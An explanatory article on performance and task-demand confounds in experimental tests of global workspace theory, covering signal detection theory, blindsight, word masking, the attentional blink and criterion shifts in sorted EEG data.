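# Controlling for performance and task demands in tests of global workspace theory

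## The contrastive method, global workspace theory and what a confound is

According to global workspace theory (GWT), information in the brain is conscious when it enters a limited-capacity store and the store broadcasts it to many specialised processes, such as those for speech, memory, planning and movement. The psychologist Bernard Baars set out the theory in the 1980s. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a neural version, the global neuronal workspace, which includes claims about particular kinds of neuron and the timing of brain activity.

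To test GWT, researchers usually compare people's brain activity when they are aware of something, such as a word on a screen, with their activity when they miss it. But researchers can't change awareness without changing other things too. Someone who sees the word can usually also name it, remember it and press a key in response to it, and someone who misses it usually can't. A difference in brain activity could therefore come from awareness or from any of these other differences.

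### The contrastive method

Baars (1988), in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, complained that psychology had never treated consciousness as a variable. William James wanted to reduce every psychological event to conscious experience, and the behaviourists refused to discuss consciousness at all. Under either approach, nobody could compare a conscious process with a similar unconscious one. The contrastive method, which Baars proposed, does this by comparing a condition in which people are aware of a stimulus with one in which they are not, and attributing the difference to consciousness.

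Baars wanted to begin with clear cases. A conscious event had to be one that people could report and an experimenter could verify independently. An unconscious event had to be one that people couldn't report even under the best conditions, and there had to be strong evidence that it occurred. In his example, readers are conscious of the words in a sentence, but even professional linguists don't claim to observe their own minds parsing its grammar. He regretted how much effort went into the "zero-point problem" of where exactly consciousness begins, and thought the arguments over subliminal perception should wait.

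Experimenters have mostly worked near the threshold of awareness, where they can use the same kind of stimulus on both sides of the comparison. Recognising a word and parsing a sentence, by contrast, differ in almost everything else as well as in whether they are conscious. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco list the usual techniques in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*. Experimenters mask the target with a second image shown immediately before or after it, show a different image to each eye so that one vanishes from view, lower the contrast, shorten the exposure, use ambiguous figures that people see now one way and now another, or disturb the visual system with magnetic pulses. They then subtract the brain activity of the unaware condition from that of the aware one. They can attribute the remaining activity to consciousness only if nothing else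 differed between the conditions, which is very hard to achieve.

### What the theory claims and predicts

According to global workspace theory (GWT), vision, language and motor control each rely on specialised circuits that run fast, in parallel and without awareness. These circuits work largely in isolation, which suits routine tasks but not new ones that require several circuits to combine their information. The theory proposes that they do this through a global workspace, which takes in one piece of information at a time, or very few, and makes it available to all the other circuits. Because the workspace can hold so little, pieces of information compete to enter it.

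In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on a workspace-like structure in a language model, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) state the theory's central claim that to be conscious of information is to have it enter the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". They use the workspace's limited capacity to explain why people absorbed in one task can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit, and why handling one stimulus can delay perception of the next by hundreds of milliseconds.

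Proponents of global workspace theory (GWT) mean access consciousness, the availability of information for report, reasoning and the control of action. Philosophers distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like. Some think people experience more than they can access, and others doubt that either occurs without the other. This disagreement affects how researchers interpret the experiments. Speech is among the processes that receive the broadcast, so a defender of GWT can take "I saw it" as good evidence that the stimulus entered the workspace. A critic who thinks people experience more than they can access will take the same words as evidence about access only.

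In the neural version, the workspace is a network of neurons whose long axons connect distant parts of the cortex. These neurons occur throughout the brain but are densest in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. When they receive a signal, for example from visual cortex, they amplify it, sustain it and send it to other areas. On this account, a sudden, self-sustaining spread of activity, called ignition, marks the signal's entry into the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache put ignition at about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus and describe it as nonlinear, meaning that a slightly stronger input can shift the network from a small response to a large one, with little in between.

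Many researchers have looked for ignition in the P3b, a late positive wave in the electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of voltages at the scalp) that is largest over the parietal part of the head. The P3b belongs to a broader component, the P3, which *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* (Morales, Chiang and Lau, 2015) places between 300 and 650 milliseconds. Ignition is a hypothesized network behavior, and it is only one of the things that might produce a P3b.

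GWT predicts that an unseen stimulus will produce a limited wave of activity in the specialised circuits, which soon dies away. A seen stimulus should produce the same early wave followed by ignition, with strong activity across prefrontal cortex and many connected regions, including a boost to the sensory circuits where the signal began. With a stimulus exactly at threshold, the network should ignite on some trials and not on others, so its responses should form two clusters rather than spread around a single average. A seen stimulus without any late, widespread activity, or an unseen stimulus with plenty of it, would count against the neural version of the theory.

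If the broadcast reaches the systems that control decisions and actions, GWT also predicts that people will do more with what they see than with what they miss. Better performance may therefore be one of the effects of consciousness, and researchers disagree over whether an experiment on GWT should hold the underlying signal constant.

### Stimulus, signal, performance and report

Stimulus strength is the physical intensity, contrast or duration of the stimulus. Signal strength is how discriminable the stimulus is to the perceiver. The two usually rise together, but attention and internal noise can change signal strength while the stimulus stays the same. Performance is how well a person does the task, such as telling a left tilt from a right tilt. Reported awareness is what the person says about whether they saw the stimulus.

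Everyday cases confound conscious experience with other factors. Morales and colleagues describe two friends with equally good eyesight who watch a dark road from the same car. One shouts about a branch in the lane that the other has not noticed. The friends seem to differ in conscious experience, but the one who shouts also detects the branch better, and would do better at locating it or telling it from a snake. The stimulus is much the same for both, but the signal, the performance and the report probably all differ.

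Objective measures test what people can do with a stimulus, typically by having them choose between fixed alternatives. For subjective measures, people report on their experience. They may answer "seen" or "unseen", rate visibility on a scale such as the four-point Perceptual Awareness Scale (from no awareness to clear awareness), state their confidence in their answers, or bet on them.

In *How can we measure awareness?*, Timmermans and Cleeremans trace the disagreement between subjective and objective measures to 1885, when Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow found that they could judge which of two objects was heavier or brighter even when they reported no confidence. In 1898 Boris Sidis showed people cards from so far away that they reported seeing nothing, yet they guessed better than chance whether a card held a letter or a digit. In the 1950s Charles Eriksen suggested that such people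 might see something faint but decline to call it seeing. Many researchers then switched to objective measures and counted anyone who could discriminate the stimulus as aware of it.

Treating discrimination as awareness also has problems. It rules out discrimination without awareness by definition, even though above-chance choices may draw on unconscious processing. Showing that someone has no sensitivity at all means arguing from a null result, which takes a great deal of data. The measure also depends on the task. Timmermans and Cleeremans cite an experiment in which scores fell when participants had to divide attention between a masked stimulus and the one after it. Reports have different weaknesses, since people may leave out a glimpse they consider irrelevant, and unconscious processing may influence what they say. Morales and colleagues conclude that researchers should use reports to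 decide who counts as aware, while keeping objective performance equal. They point out that a person who hallucinates has an experience with nothing there to discriminate.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory measures separately how well people can tell a stimulus from noise and how readily they say "seen". Suppose a screen shows a faint dot on half the trials and nothing on the other half. Saying "seen" is a hit when the dot is there and a false alarm when it isn't. On every trial the person's visual system produces internal evidence for a dot, and noise makes the amount vary. In the simplest model, evidence on empty trials follows a bell curve centred on zero, and evidence on dot trials follows a curve of the same width centred higher up. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres in units of the curves' standard deviation. The criterion,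 written k here, is the amount of evidence above which the person says "seen".

The formula follows from the picture. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the curve below it, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The false-alarm rate is the share of the noise curve above k, which makes z(false alarms) equal to −k. The hit rate is the share of the dot curve above k, which makes z(hits) equal to d′ − k. Subtract one from the other and the criterion drops out:

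d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Now take two imaginary observers.

| | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ | Criterion k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer A | 69% | 31% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Observer B | 50% | 16% | 0.00 | −0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both observers have a d′ of about 1, so they are equally good at telling a dot from an empty screen, but Observer A reports seeing 69% of the dots and Observer B only half of them. Percent correct would slightly misrepresent their equal sensitivity, since A is right on 69% of trials and B on 67%. With a more extreme criterion, it would be badly misleading.

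In their 2015 paper, Morales and colleagues extend the model to a choice between two stimuli. One criterion separates "it was A" from "it was B", and two more, one farther out on each side, mark where the evidence is strong enough for the person to report awareness. Noise sometimes pushes the evidence far out on the wrong side, so the model correctly predicts that people will sometimes be sure they saw the target but be wrong about what it was. An older rival, high threshold theory, holds that the brain either processes a stimulus or does not, with nothing in between. It predicts that hits plotted against false alarms will form a straight line as people become more or less willing to say "seen". In most visual experiments the plot is curved, as signal detection theory predicts. This means that the brain has usually processed some information about the stimulus even on "unseen" trials.

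### Blindsight

Blindsight is the standard case of performance without reported awareness. It follows damage to primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. The most studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere in a traffic accident at the age of eight, as Phillips recounts in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*. GY says he lost all his vision to the right, and as a boy he walked into lamp-posts. Yet when experimenters make him choose, he can tell which way something is moving in that "blind" field, in some conditions with almost no errors. An earlier patient, DB, could tell X's from O's in a region where he reported seeing nothing. On the orthodox reading, such patients use visual information to make deliberate choices with no awareness of it.

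Phillips thinks people with blindsight have conscious vision that is severely degraded and unlike normal vision, and that they don't acknowledge it because their criterion is very conservative. Some evidence supports this view. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that when GY had to say yes or no to a stimulus, his criterion was about 2 standard deviations above the neutral point. When he had to pick which of two time intervals contained the stimulus, he was close to neutral, because he could compare the intervals and choose the one with the stronger signal. Under the standard model, someone with a d′ of 2 and GY's yes-or-no criterion would behave much like a person with blindsight, acknowledging only 16% of stimuli but picking the right interval 92% of the time.

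Defenders of the orthodox reading point out that even when experimenters match GY's performance in his sighted and blind fields, he reports awareness mainly in the sighted one. Phillips replies that equal scores don't imply equal vision. A colour-blind driver can tell from a traffic light's position that it means stop, and someone who can't recognise shapes can tell from its colour. If GY's experience in the blind field is odd and impoverished, he may be reluctant to call it seeing.

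Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, answer with the details of one such experiment. The experimenters weakened the stimuli in GY's good field until he discriminated equally well in both fields. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind one. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers in the blind field as in the good one, which is hard to reconcile with general caution. But his bets in the blind field tracked his accuracy less well from trial to trial, so he seemed to know that he was doing well overall but not which answers were right.

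Michel and Lau also draw on a finding about stationary stimuli. Sensitivity in a two-interval choice should be √2 times sensitivity in a yes-or-no task. For stationary stimuli in GY's blind field the ratio was larger, as though some information were available for choosing but not for detecting. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar gap in two macaques with damage to primary visual cortex on one side, but not for faint stimuli in the animals' normal field. Phillips attributes GY's result to an unstable criterion, which makes yes-or-no sensitivity look lower than it is. Michel and Lau are willing to accept that the criterion is unstable, but they ask why this should affect stationary stimuli and not moving ones, which GY is sometimes aware of. Perhaps conscious experience normally keeps a criterion steady.

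This stems from a disagreement about what a criterion is. Phillips treats GY's criterion as a policy for answering questions. Michel and Lau suggest that there may also be a perceptual criterion, a level that sensory activity must reach before the person has any experience, whatever they decide to say. They cite visual illusions that change how things look and show up in the data as a shift in criterion. Researchers can't distinguish the two kinds of criterion using only hits and false alarms. Michel and Lau also argue that if every shift in criterion were only a shift in answering, awareness could never differ between two conditions with equal sensitivity.

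Studies of other patients have not settled the matter. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the usual blindsight findings in a patient, GR, but concluded from a third experiment that her vision was degraded but conscious. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, varied how another patient, SL, could describe her experience. Phillips cites the result in support of his view, while Michel and Lau object that SL performed at chance in four of five tasks and still reported awareness more than half the time. GY also has a small second lesion in the parietal cortex, and nobody knows how much it matters. The betting data seem to count against the idea that he is merely reluctant to say "seen", but less so against the idea that his experience is too strange to judge well. His case does show that reports and performance can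 differ widely.

### The two confounds

A confound is a difference between conditions, other than the one under study, that could produce the result by itself. Tests of global workspace theory are especially prone to confounds from differences in performance and task demands.

A performance confound is a difference in performance capacity, the ability to do the perceptual task, that accompanies a difference in awareness. Suppose a screen shows one of four letters and then a mask. When the letter stays up for 20 milliseconds, people name it correctly 40% of the time and say they saw it 10% of the time. When it stays up for 60 milliseconds, they name it correctly 95% of the time and nearly always say they saw it. The scanner shows more prefrontal activity for the longer exposure. That extra activity could be broadcasting, as a supporter of GWT might say, or it could be a response to the better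 signal that the longer exposure gave the brain. A region that helps decide between letters might respond more to a better signal whether or not the person is conscious of anything.

Discarding the wrong answers would not fix this. A person who guesses among four letters is right a quarter of the time, so the correct answers at 20 milliseconds include many lucky guesses. Performance capacity is the person's underlying ability to answer correctly, and a correct answer on a single trial is weak evidence of it.

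A task-demand confound is a difference in reporting, deciding, remembering or task difficulty that accompanies the difference in awareness or in workspace use. Suppose every trial shows the same faint letter for the same time. The experimenter asks people to press a key if they see the letter and remember it for a quiz at the end, and otherwise to wait for the next trial. The EEG shows a large P3b when they see the letter and almost none when they don't. Even if signal strength was equal throughout, when people saw the letter they still had to decide that they had seen it, press the key and memorize the letter, whereas when they missed it they had nothing to do. Any of those tasks might produce the P3b.

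Neither remedy can replace the other. Dropping the key press and the quiz would not remove the better signal at 60 milliseconds. If the two sets of letters were equally easy to discriminate, participants would still press a key in only one group of trials.

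## Contrasts that weaken the stimulus or draw attention away

The neural case for GWT began with experiments that made people miss something they would otherwise have seen. Researchers either weakened the stimulus with a mask or drew attention away from it with something else. Between 2001 and 2009, Dehaene and his collaborators did both, with similar results. A missed stimulus still activated visual areas, but a seen one went on to produce strong activity across frontal, parietal and temporal cortex. GWT predicts this pattern, but it might also occur if the brain received less information from the missed stimulus, or if people did less with it.

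### Masked and visible words

In *Cerebral mechanisms of word masking and unconscious repetition priming*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2001) flashed four-letter French words for 29 milliseconds in a stream of blank screens and patterns of squares and diamonds. People could read a word when blanks came just before and after it, but patterns in those positions hid it. Participants had to name each word silently. Fifteen did this during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity, and another twelve during EEG. To isolate the response to the word, the researchers subtracted the activity produced by matching streams without a word.

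In a detection test, participants noticed 90.2% of the visible words and 0.7% of the masked ones, and reported a word on 0.2% of trials that had none. If we treat the group averages as one observer's results, d′ was about 4.2 for visible words and 0.4 for masked ones. When participants had to pick the masked word from two candidates, they were right 52.9% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. As Sterzer, Stein and colleagues (2014) point out in *Neural processing of visual information under interocular suppression*, a non-significant result like this one doesn't establish chance performance. But the masked words were still much harder to detect than the visible ones.

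Visible words activated a large network that included prefrontal and parietal cortex. Within this network, masked words activated only visual areas on the left, including the fusiform gyrus (a region on the underside of the brain that responds to written words), and a small area of left precentral cortex, towards the back of the frontal lobe. A second experiment, with ten people, showed that this activity carried information about the words, so the brain can identify a string of letters that the person never reports seeing. Participants classified a visible word faster if the same word had just appeared masked, even when one was in capitals and the other in lower case. The fusiform gyrus also responded less to the repeated word.

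However, masking had weakened the signal long before it could reach prefrontal cortex. Masked words produced 19% as much activity as visible ones in the visual areas just beyond primary visual cortex, 8.6% in the fusiform gyrus and 5.2% in precentral cortex. In the EEG, the first visual wave was about 23% as large for masked words as for visible ones, the next was about 8% as large, and there was no P3. Dehaene and colleagues concluded that masking starts early and has a gradual influence at each successive stage. If so, this gradual weakening may explain the missing prefrontal activity without supposing that a separate process failed to start. They also acknowledged that some of the extra activity for visible words probably came from naming them.

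Electrodes inside the brain showed the timing much more clearly. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, recorded from 176 sites in ten people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted the electrodes to plan surgery. Each word again appeared for 29 milliseconds. A row of hash signs came before it, and either a row of ampersands or nothing came after. The patients had to say whether the word was threatening. Their d′ was 2.24 without the ampersands and 0.02 with them.

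Visible words affected 68.8% of the sites and masked words 24.4%. Of the 19 frontal sites, visible words affected 18 and masked words 6. However, all 19 were in two patients, and none was in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region important to the theory. The effects lasted 378 milliseconds on average for visible words and 60 milliseconds for masked words. The two responses began alike, then diverged at about 215 milliseconds in the occipital lobe, 275 in the temporal lobe and 347 in the frontal lobe. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds, visible words, unlike masked words, also brought distant sites into synchrony, meaning that their oscillations kept a steady relation to each other.

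Gaillard and colleagues acknowledged two confounds. They wrote that they were comparing "the correlates of a conscious representation with those of a degraded nonconscious representation", and that the patients could do the task only when they saw the word. Michel (2017), in *Methodological Artefacts in Consciousness Science*, calls these two kinds of confound prerequisites and consequences of an experience. Activity in the retina is a prerequisite of seeing a rose, and thinking of the rose's smell is a consequence. A comparison of masked and visible words picks up both kinds of activity, along with whatever makes the word conscious.

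To address the concern about the task, the researchers argued that patients worked harder on masked words, since they took about 1,640 milliseconds to answer, compared with 1,300 for visible ones. But that difference was not significant, and greater effort would not show that patients had a word to judge.

They also argued that the shared start and later divergence refute any account on which conscious and unconscious processing differ only in amount. This conclusion seems too strong. The second mask appeared only after the word had gone, so it could hardly change the first burst of activity, but it could cut short the activity that followed. Two conditions that differed only in how long the visual signal lasted would also start alike and then diverge. In addition, about a quarter of the masked words' effects were still present 600 to 700 milliseconds after the word, which GWT had not predicted.

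### The attentional blink

When people search a rapid series of images for two targets, they often miss the second if it comes a few hundred milliseconds after the first, an effect called the attentional blink. Experiments using this effect avoid the most obvious fault of the masking experiments, since the second target can be physically the same whether or not people see it.

In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, Sergent and Dehaene (2004) asked people to rate the visibility of a target word shown during the attentional blink on a continuous scale. People mostly didn't use the middle of the scale. They either identified a word as well as they did outside the blink or failed to detect it at all. Sergent and Dehaene took this as evidence for a sharp transition into consciousness.

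Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene followed this up in 2005 with EEG. Participants identified a first target, such as the string XOOX, and rated the visibility of a second, such as CINQ, the French for "five". The second target came either 258 milliseconds after the first, during the blink, or 688 milliseconds after it. The early visual waves were the same for seen and missed words. The responses began to differ in an intermediate period, and from about 270 milliseconds activity spread through frontal, parietal and temporal cortex only when people saw the word. Dehaene (2026) still presents this experiment in his lectures at the Collège de France and emphasises that the late waves fell into two groups, as the visibility ratings did.

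The attentional blink does not hold everything constant, because it works by occupying attention, which can weaken the signal. *Timing the path to perception*, Ganguli's news report on the 2005 study, says that the sooner people became conscious of the first target, the more likely they were to see the second. When they saw the second target, they had probably finished more of the first task and had more attention to spare. They also performed better on the second target in those trials, because they could identify the words they saw but couldn't detect the ones they missed.

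Attention can affect even the first cortical stage of vision. Sterzer and colleagues review an fMRI experiment that varied attention and visibility separately. The experimenters showed a moving pattern to one eye and hid it by flashing shapes to the other. Participants either attended to the pattern or did a demanding letter task elsewhere on the screen. Primary visual cortex responded more to attended patterns, whether or not people could see them, and visibility made no detectable difference. A similar experiment with much more data later found an effect of visibility, so the first probably lacked the statistical power to detect one. Because attention changed the response even to invisible patterns, differences in brain activity during the attentional blink may not reflect awareness alone.

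The matching early waves are some evidence that the signal was equal at first. Gaillard and colleagues considered the attentional blink a better test than masking because it doesn't degrade the stimulus. But two words can produce the same first wave and still differ in how well the brain later identifies them. The separation during the intermediate period could be the beginning of conscious access or a growing difference in signal quality.

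### Masks at graded delays

*Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene, 2007) varied masking in small steps to test whether brain activity climbs steadily or suddenly jumps. Comparing two extremes, such as a clear word and a heavily masked one, can't show this. Twelve people saw a digit for 16 milliseconds, followed by a mask of letters surrounding its position. The mask began 16, 33, 50, 66, 83 or 100 milliseconds after the digit. Participants said whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, then rated its visibility by moving a cursor along a 21-position scale.

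Visibility and accuracy both rose along S-shaped curves, with most of the change between 33 and 66 milliseconds. The midpoint averaged 43.9 milliseconds for visibility and 40.8 for accuracy, and people with a later midpoint on one curve usually had a later midpoint on the other.

Two early EEG waves hardly changed with the delay. Others grew quickly as the delay rose from 16 to 50 milliseconds and then levelled off. Only the P3 followed the S-shaped curve, with a jump between 33 and 66 milliseconds. The researchers also compared seen and unseen digits at the 50-millisecond delay in the nine participants who had enough of both. The EEG responses were the same until about 270 milliseconds, when the response to seen digits became larger.

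The signal varied even though the digit was identical throughout. The N2, a wave over the back of the head, began at a fixed time after the digit and ended at a roughly fixed time after the mask. A later mask therefore gave visual areas longer to process the digit. Because accuracy and visibility rose almost together, a P3 that tracks one will also track the other, so the curve alone can't show which of them the P3 reflects.

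The statistics were not strong either. The difference in shape between the P3 and the N2 had a p-value of 0.021, or 0.039 after adjusting for the P3's larger size, and the researchers had tested several waves. Del Cul and colleagues acknowledged that the P3 result could be a false positive, though they thought this unlikely because two analyses agreed and their theory had predicted it. They also found a small P3 when people reported not seeing the digit at the 50-millisecond delay. It was larger than the response to the mask alone, and on these trials people could still compare the digit with 5 better than chance.

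### The argument from an abrupt late response

Defenders of GWT have a good reply to the objection that the P3 merely reflects signal strength. If it did, it should grow in the same way as the signal. In the graded masking experiment, the delay increased in even steps and the early responses changed smoothly or hardly at all, but the late response jumped. A weak signal can explain a small P3, but it doesn't obviously explain why a slightly stronger signal should produce a much larger one. Ignition explains the jump because it is nonlinear.

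This rules out the simplest version of the performance confound, in which late activity is proportional to the signal. It doesn't rule out a smooth signal followed by a decision. Take an imaginary observer whose average evidence for a digit rises by one standard deviation with each increase in mask delay, and who says "seen" when the evidence on a trial exceeds a criterion of 2.5. With normally distributed noise,

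proportion seen = Φ(average evidence − 2.5)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Mask delay | Average evidence | Proportion seen |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 0 | 1% |
| 33 ms | 1 | 7% |
| 50 ms | 2 | 31% |
| 66 ms | 3 | 69% |
| 83 ms | 4 | 93% |
| 100 ms | 5 | 99% |

The evidence rises in equal steps, but the proportion of digits the observer reports seeing rises by 38 percentage points between the middle delays and by only 6 at either end. Suppose that deciding "I saw it" triggers a further process, such as storing the digit in memory, and that this process produces a P3. The average P3 will then follow the last column, jumping between the middle delays even if the observer's experience also became clearer in equal steps.

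Some work by GWT's proponents links ignition closely to decision-making. *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period* (Marti et al., 2011) describes a model with a central stage that accumulates noisy sensory evidence until it reaches a decision threshold. The stage can handle only one task at a time, which would help to explain the attentional blink. Defenders and critics of GWT would expect the same jump in neural activity at this threshold, but they can interpret it differently. A defender can say that reaching the threshold is what entering the workspace consists of, while a critic can say that the person was already having the experience and has now made up their mind about it.

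The clustering of visibility ratings is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the ends of a rating scale can create clusters. Suppose sensory evidence follows a single bell curve, and people use the lowest of 21 positions for anything more than half a standard deviation below the middle and the highest for anything more than half a standard deviation above. About 31% of ratings will fall at each end and about 2% at each of the other 19 positions, so the ratings will form two clusters even though the sensory evidence forms only one. *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?* (Overgaard, 2006) challenged Sergent and Dehaene's conclusion and compared different methods of report, in the context of theories that treat conscious perception as a continuum of clarity.

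Other researchers have tried to avoid visibility scales by asking people to reproduce a feature of the target, such as its colour, as exactly as they can. If people either see the target or miss it, their responses should be a mixture of close matches and random guesses. *The Attentional Blink Reveals the Probabilistic Nature of Discrete Conscious Perception* reports that the time between two targets changed how often people saw the second one but not how precisely they represented it, which supports an all-or-none step. *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum* reports the opposite conclusion from 112 people and four methods, including the blink and masking. A signal detection model with a single continuum accounted for all the data, once the researchers allowed for how different the stimuli look to people. A mixture and a continuum seem able to produce the same sort of errors,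 so behaviour alone hasn't settled whether perception is all-or-none or graded.

### Separating ignition from a decision

The accuracy data from the graded masking experiment support GWT more strongly than the visibility ratings do. A person choosing between "larger than 5" and "smaller than 5" doesn't need to decide whether they saw anything. In the standard model, an unbiased person is right on a proportion Φ(d′/2) of trials. As d′ rises from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, accuracy rises from 50% to 69%, 84% and 93%, so the first step brings the largest gain. But Del Cul and colleagues found that accuracy rose faster between 33 and 66 milliseconds than between 16 and 33. A cautious criterion for saying "seen", applied to evidence that grows evenly from zero, can't produce that pattern, so the evidence itself probably grew unevenly.

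Ignition could explain a jump in the evidence, but so could competition between the digit and the mask in the visual system, since the researchers suspected that a mask at the shortest delay interferes before the signal reaches the cortex. If the evidence did jump, people's ability to do the task jumped too, which brings back the performance confound.

Neural responses on single trials would be more informative than averages. At threshold, GWT predicts two clusters of responses, and changing the mask's timing should change the proportion of large ones. If late activity is graded and people apply a threshold only when they answer, the responses should form one cluster whose centre shifts with the mask's timing. But two clusters would also appear if each decision to say "seen" were followed by a large neural response, so finding them would not distinguish ignition from the effects of the decision.

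Changing people's criterion could help decide between the two explanations, for example by paying them more for correctly saying "seen" and fining them less for false alarms. Sensitivity should stay about the same. If the P3 follows the decision, its jump should move to shorter mask delays, where people now begin to say "seen". If it marks ignition at a fixed level of input, the jump should stay where it was. The result might still be ambiguous, because the payments could also change how people attend, and attention may lower the level of input needed for ignition.

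Another approach is to stop asking participants for a decision. If late activity still splits into two clusters when nobody has asked for a report, the split is unlikely to come from preparing one. Sergent and colleagues described such a split in 2021. Participants might still silently decide that they had noticed something, so this result would be stronger evidence against an explanation based on reporting than against one based on decisions in general.

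## Identical stimuli sorted by what people report

Researchers can remove the physical difference between seen and missed stimuli by showing the same faint stimulus hundreds of times. They set its strength near the threshold of awareness, so that people see it on some trials and miss it on others, and then compare brain activity between the two groups of trials. This is called post hoc sorting because researchers group the trials only after the participant reports. Del Cul and colleagues did this with digits at the 50-millisecond mask delay, and Sergent and colleagues did it with words in the attentional blink.

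When identical stimuli are sorted by report, stimulus strength is constant but the strength of the internal signal still varies. Attention drifts and neural activity is noisy, so the same faint dot produces a stronger signal on some trials than on others. People tend to say "seen" when the signal is strong, so the seen trials will mostly be the ones with the stronger signal.

### How sorting separates strong signals from weak ones

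Take the standard signal detection model, with a faint dot that gives a d′ of 1. The internal response averages 1 when the dot is there and 0 when the screen is empty, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If k is again the criterion, φ the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ the proportion of the curve below it, the average response to the dot is

seen trials: 1 + φ(k − 1) / [1 − Φ(k − 1)]

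unseen trials: 1 − φ(k − 1) / Φ(k − 1)

When k is 0.5, φ is 0.352 and 69% of the dots count as seen. Seen trials average 1 + 0.352/0.691, or about 1.51, and unseen trials average 1 − 0.352/0.309, or about −0.14. The table also includes two stricter criteria.

| Criterion | Dots reported as seen | Average response, seen | Average response, unseen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.51 | −0.14 | 1.65 |
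| 1.5 | 31% | 2.14 | 0.49 | 1.65 |
| 2.5 | 7% | 2.94 | 0.86 | 2.08 |

The dot never changes, yet the signal is at least 1.65 standard deviations stronger on seen trials in every row. A brain area that responds only to the strength of the signal would therefore be more active on seen trials, even if it has nothing to do with awareness.

A stricter criterion also raises the averages of both groups. When k rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the trials with responses between those values move from the seen group to the unseen group. They were the weakest of the seen trials and become the strongest of the unseen ones.

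The choice of criterion can change what a researcher concludes about unconscious processing. Unseen dots produce no more activity on average than an empty screen with the lenient criterion, but about half a standard deviation more with the strict one, which looks like unconscious processing. Comparing unseen dots only with the empty screens that the person also called unseen doesn't solve the problem, since the difference is still 0.37 standard deviations with the lenient criterion and 0.63 with the strict one.

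The performance confound is easy to find in real data. In *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli*, Stein, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) showed people masked faces and houses and asked on every trial whether the image was a face or a house and whether it was visible. People's d′ for telling faces from houses was 3.50 on trials they called visible and 1.20 on trials they called invisible, even though the masks differed only slightly in contrast.

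### Shifting the criterion with fines

Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, tested whether criterion shifts affect sorted brain data as the model implies. They first simulated thousands of trials with and without a signal and sorted them using a lenient and a strict criterion. They then estimated how well a decoder could tell signal trials from noise trials in each group. The strict criterion improved decoding for both seen and unseen trials when the two criteria were placed symmetrically around the average signal.

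They then looked for the same effect in two EEG experiments. Participants watched a rapid stream of textures made of short lines. On 75% of trials, the texture at a fixed point in the stream contained a square whose lines ran at right angles to the background.

In the first experiment, 16 people pressed a button whenever they noticed a square, which appeared for 40 milliseconds. In some blocks they heard an unpleasant tone and lost three cents for each miss. In others they heard the tone and lost ten cents for each false alarm. The second experiment, with 26 other people and a 30-millisecond square, used the Perceptual Awareness Scale (PAS), which runs from 0 ("no experience") to 3. Participants were again penalized for misses in one session and for false alarms in the other, but the experimenters told them to keep rating what they actually experienced, whatever the feedback.

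The fines shifted the criterion a lot in both experiments but changed sensitivity only a little. The criterion here is the distance from the midpoint between the noise and signal curves.

| | Criterion, misses fined | Criterion, false alarms fined | d′, misses fined | d′, false alarms fined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | −0.30 | 0.73 | 2.12 | 2.39 |
| PAS | −0.59 | 0.60 | 1.29 | 1.59 |

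To measure neural processing, the researchers trained classifiers to tell square from no-square trials using EEG from the back of the head. They tested each person's data with classifiers trained on everyone else's, and used the same classifiers for both kinds of fine. They compared decoding at 137, 266 and 430 milliseconds after the texture appeared, the times when decoding peaked across all trials. After sorting, decoding was better under the strict criterion at the two later times but not at 137 milliseconds.

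Although d′ was also slightly higher under the strict criterion, the effect most likely came from the sorting. If people had simply perceived the squares better in that condition, decoding should have improved without sorting too, but Fahrenfort and colleagues found no significant difference between the two criteria when they analysed the same data unsorted.

In the button-press experiment, the criterion affected decoding on unseen trials, whereas in the PAS experiment it affected decoding on trials rated 1, 2 or 3 but not those rated 0. Fahrenfort and colleagues attribute this difference to lower sensitivity in the PAS experiment. If the signal is weak, the criterion may lie far above the average signal, so that only a few strong trials count as seen. Moving the criterion then changes the average of this small group more than that of the many unseen trials. In the earlier table, for instance,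 raising the criterion from 1.5 to 2.5 increases the seen average by 0.80 and the unseen average by 0.37. If the signal is strong, the unseen trials are the small group, and their average changes more.

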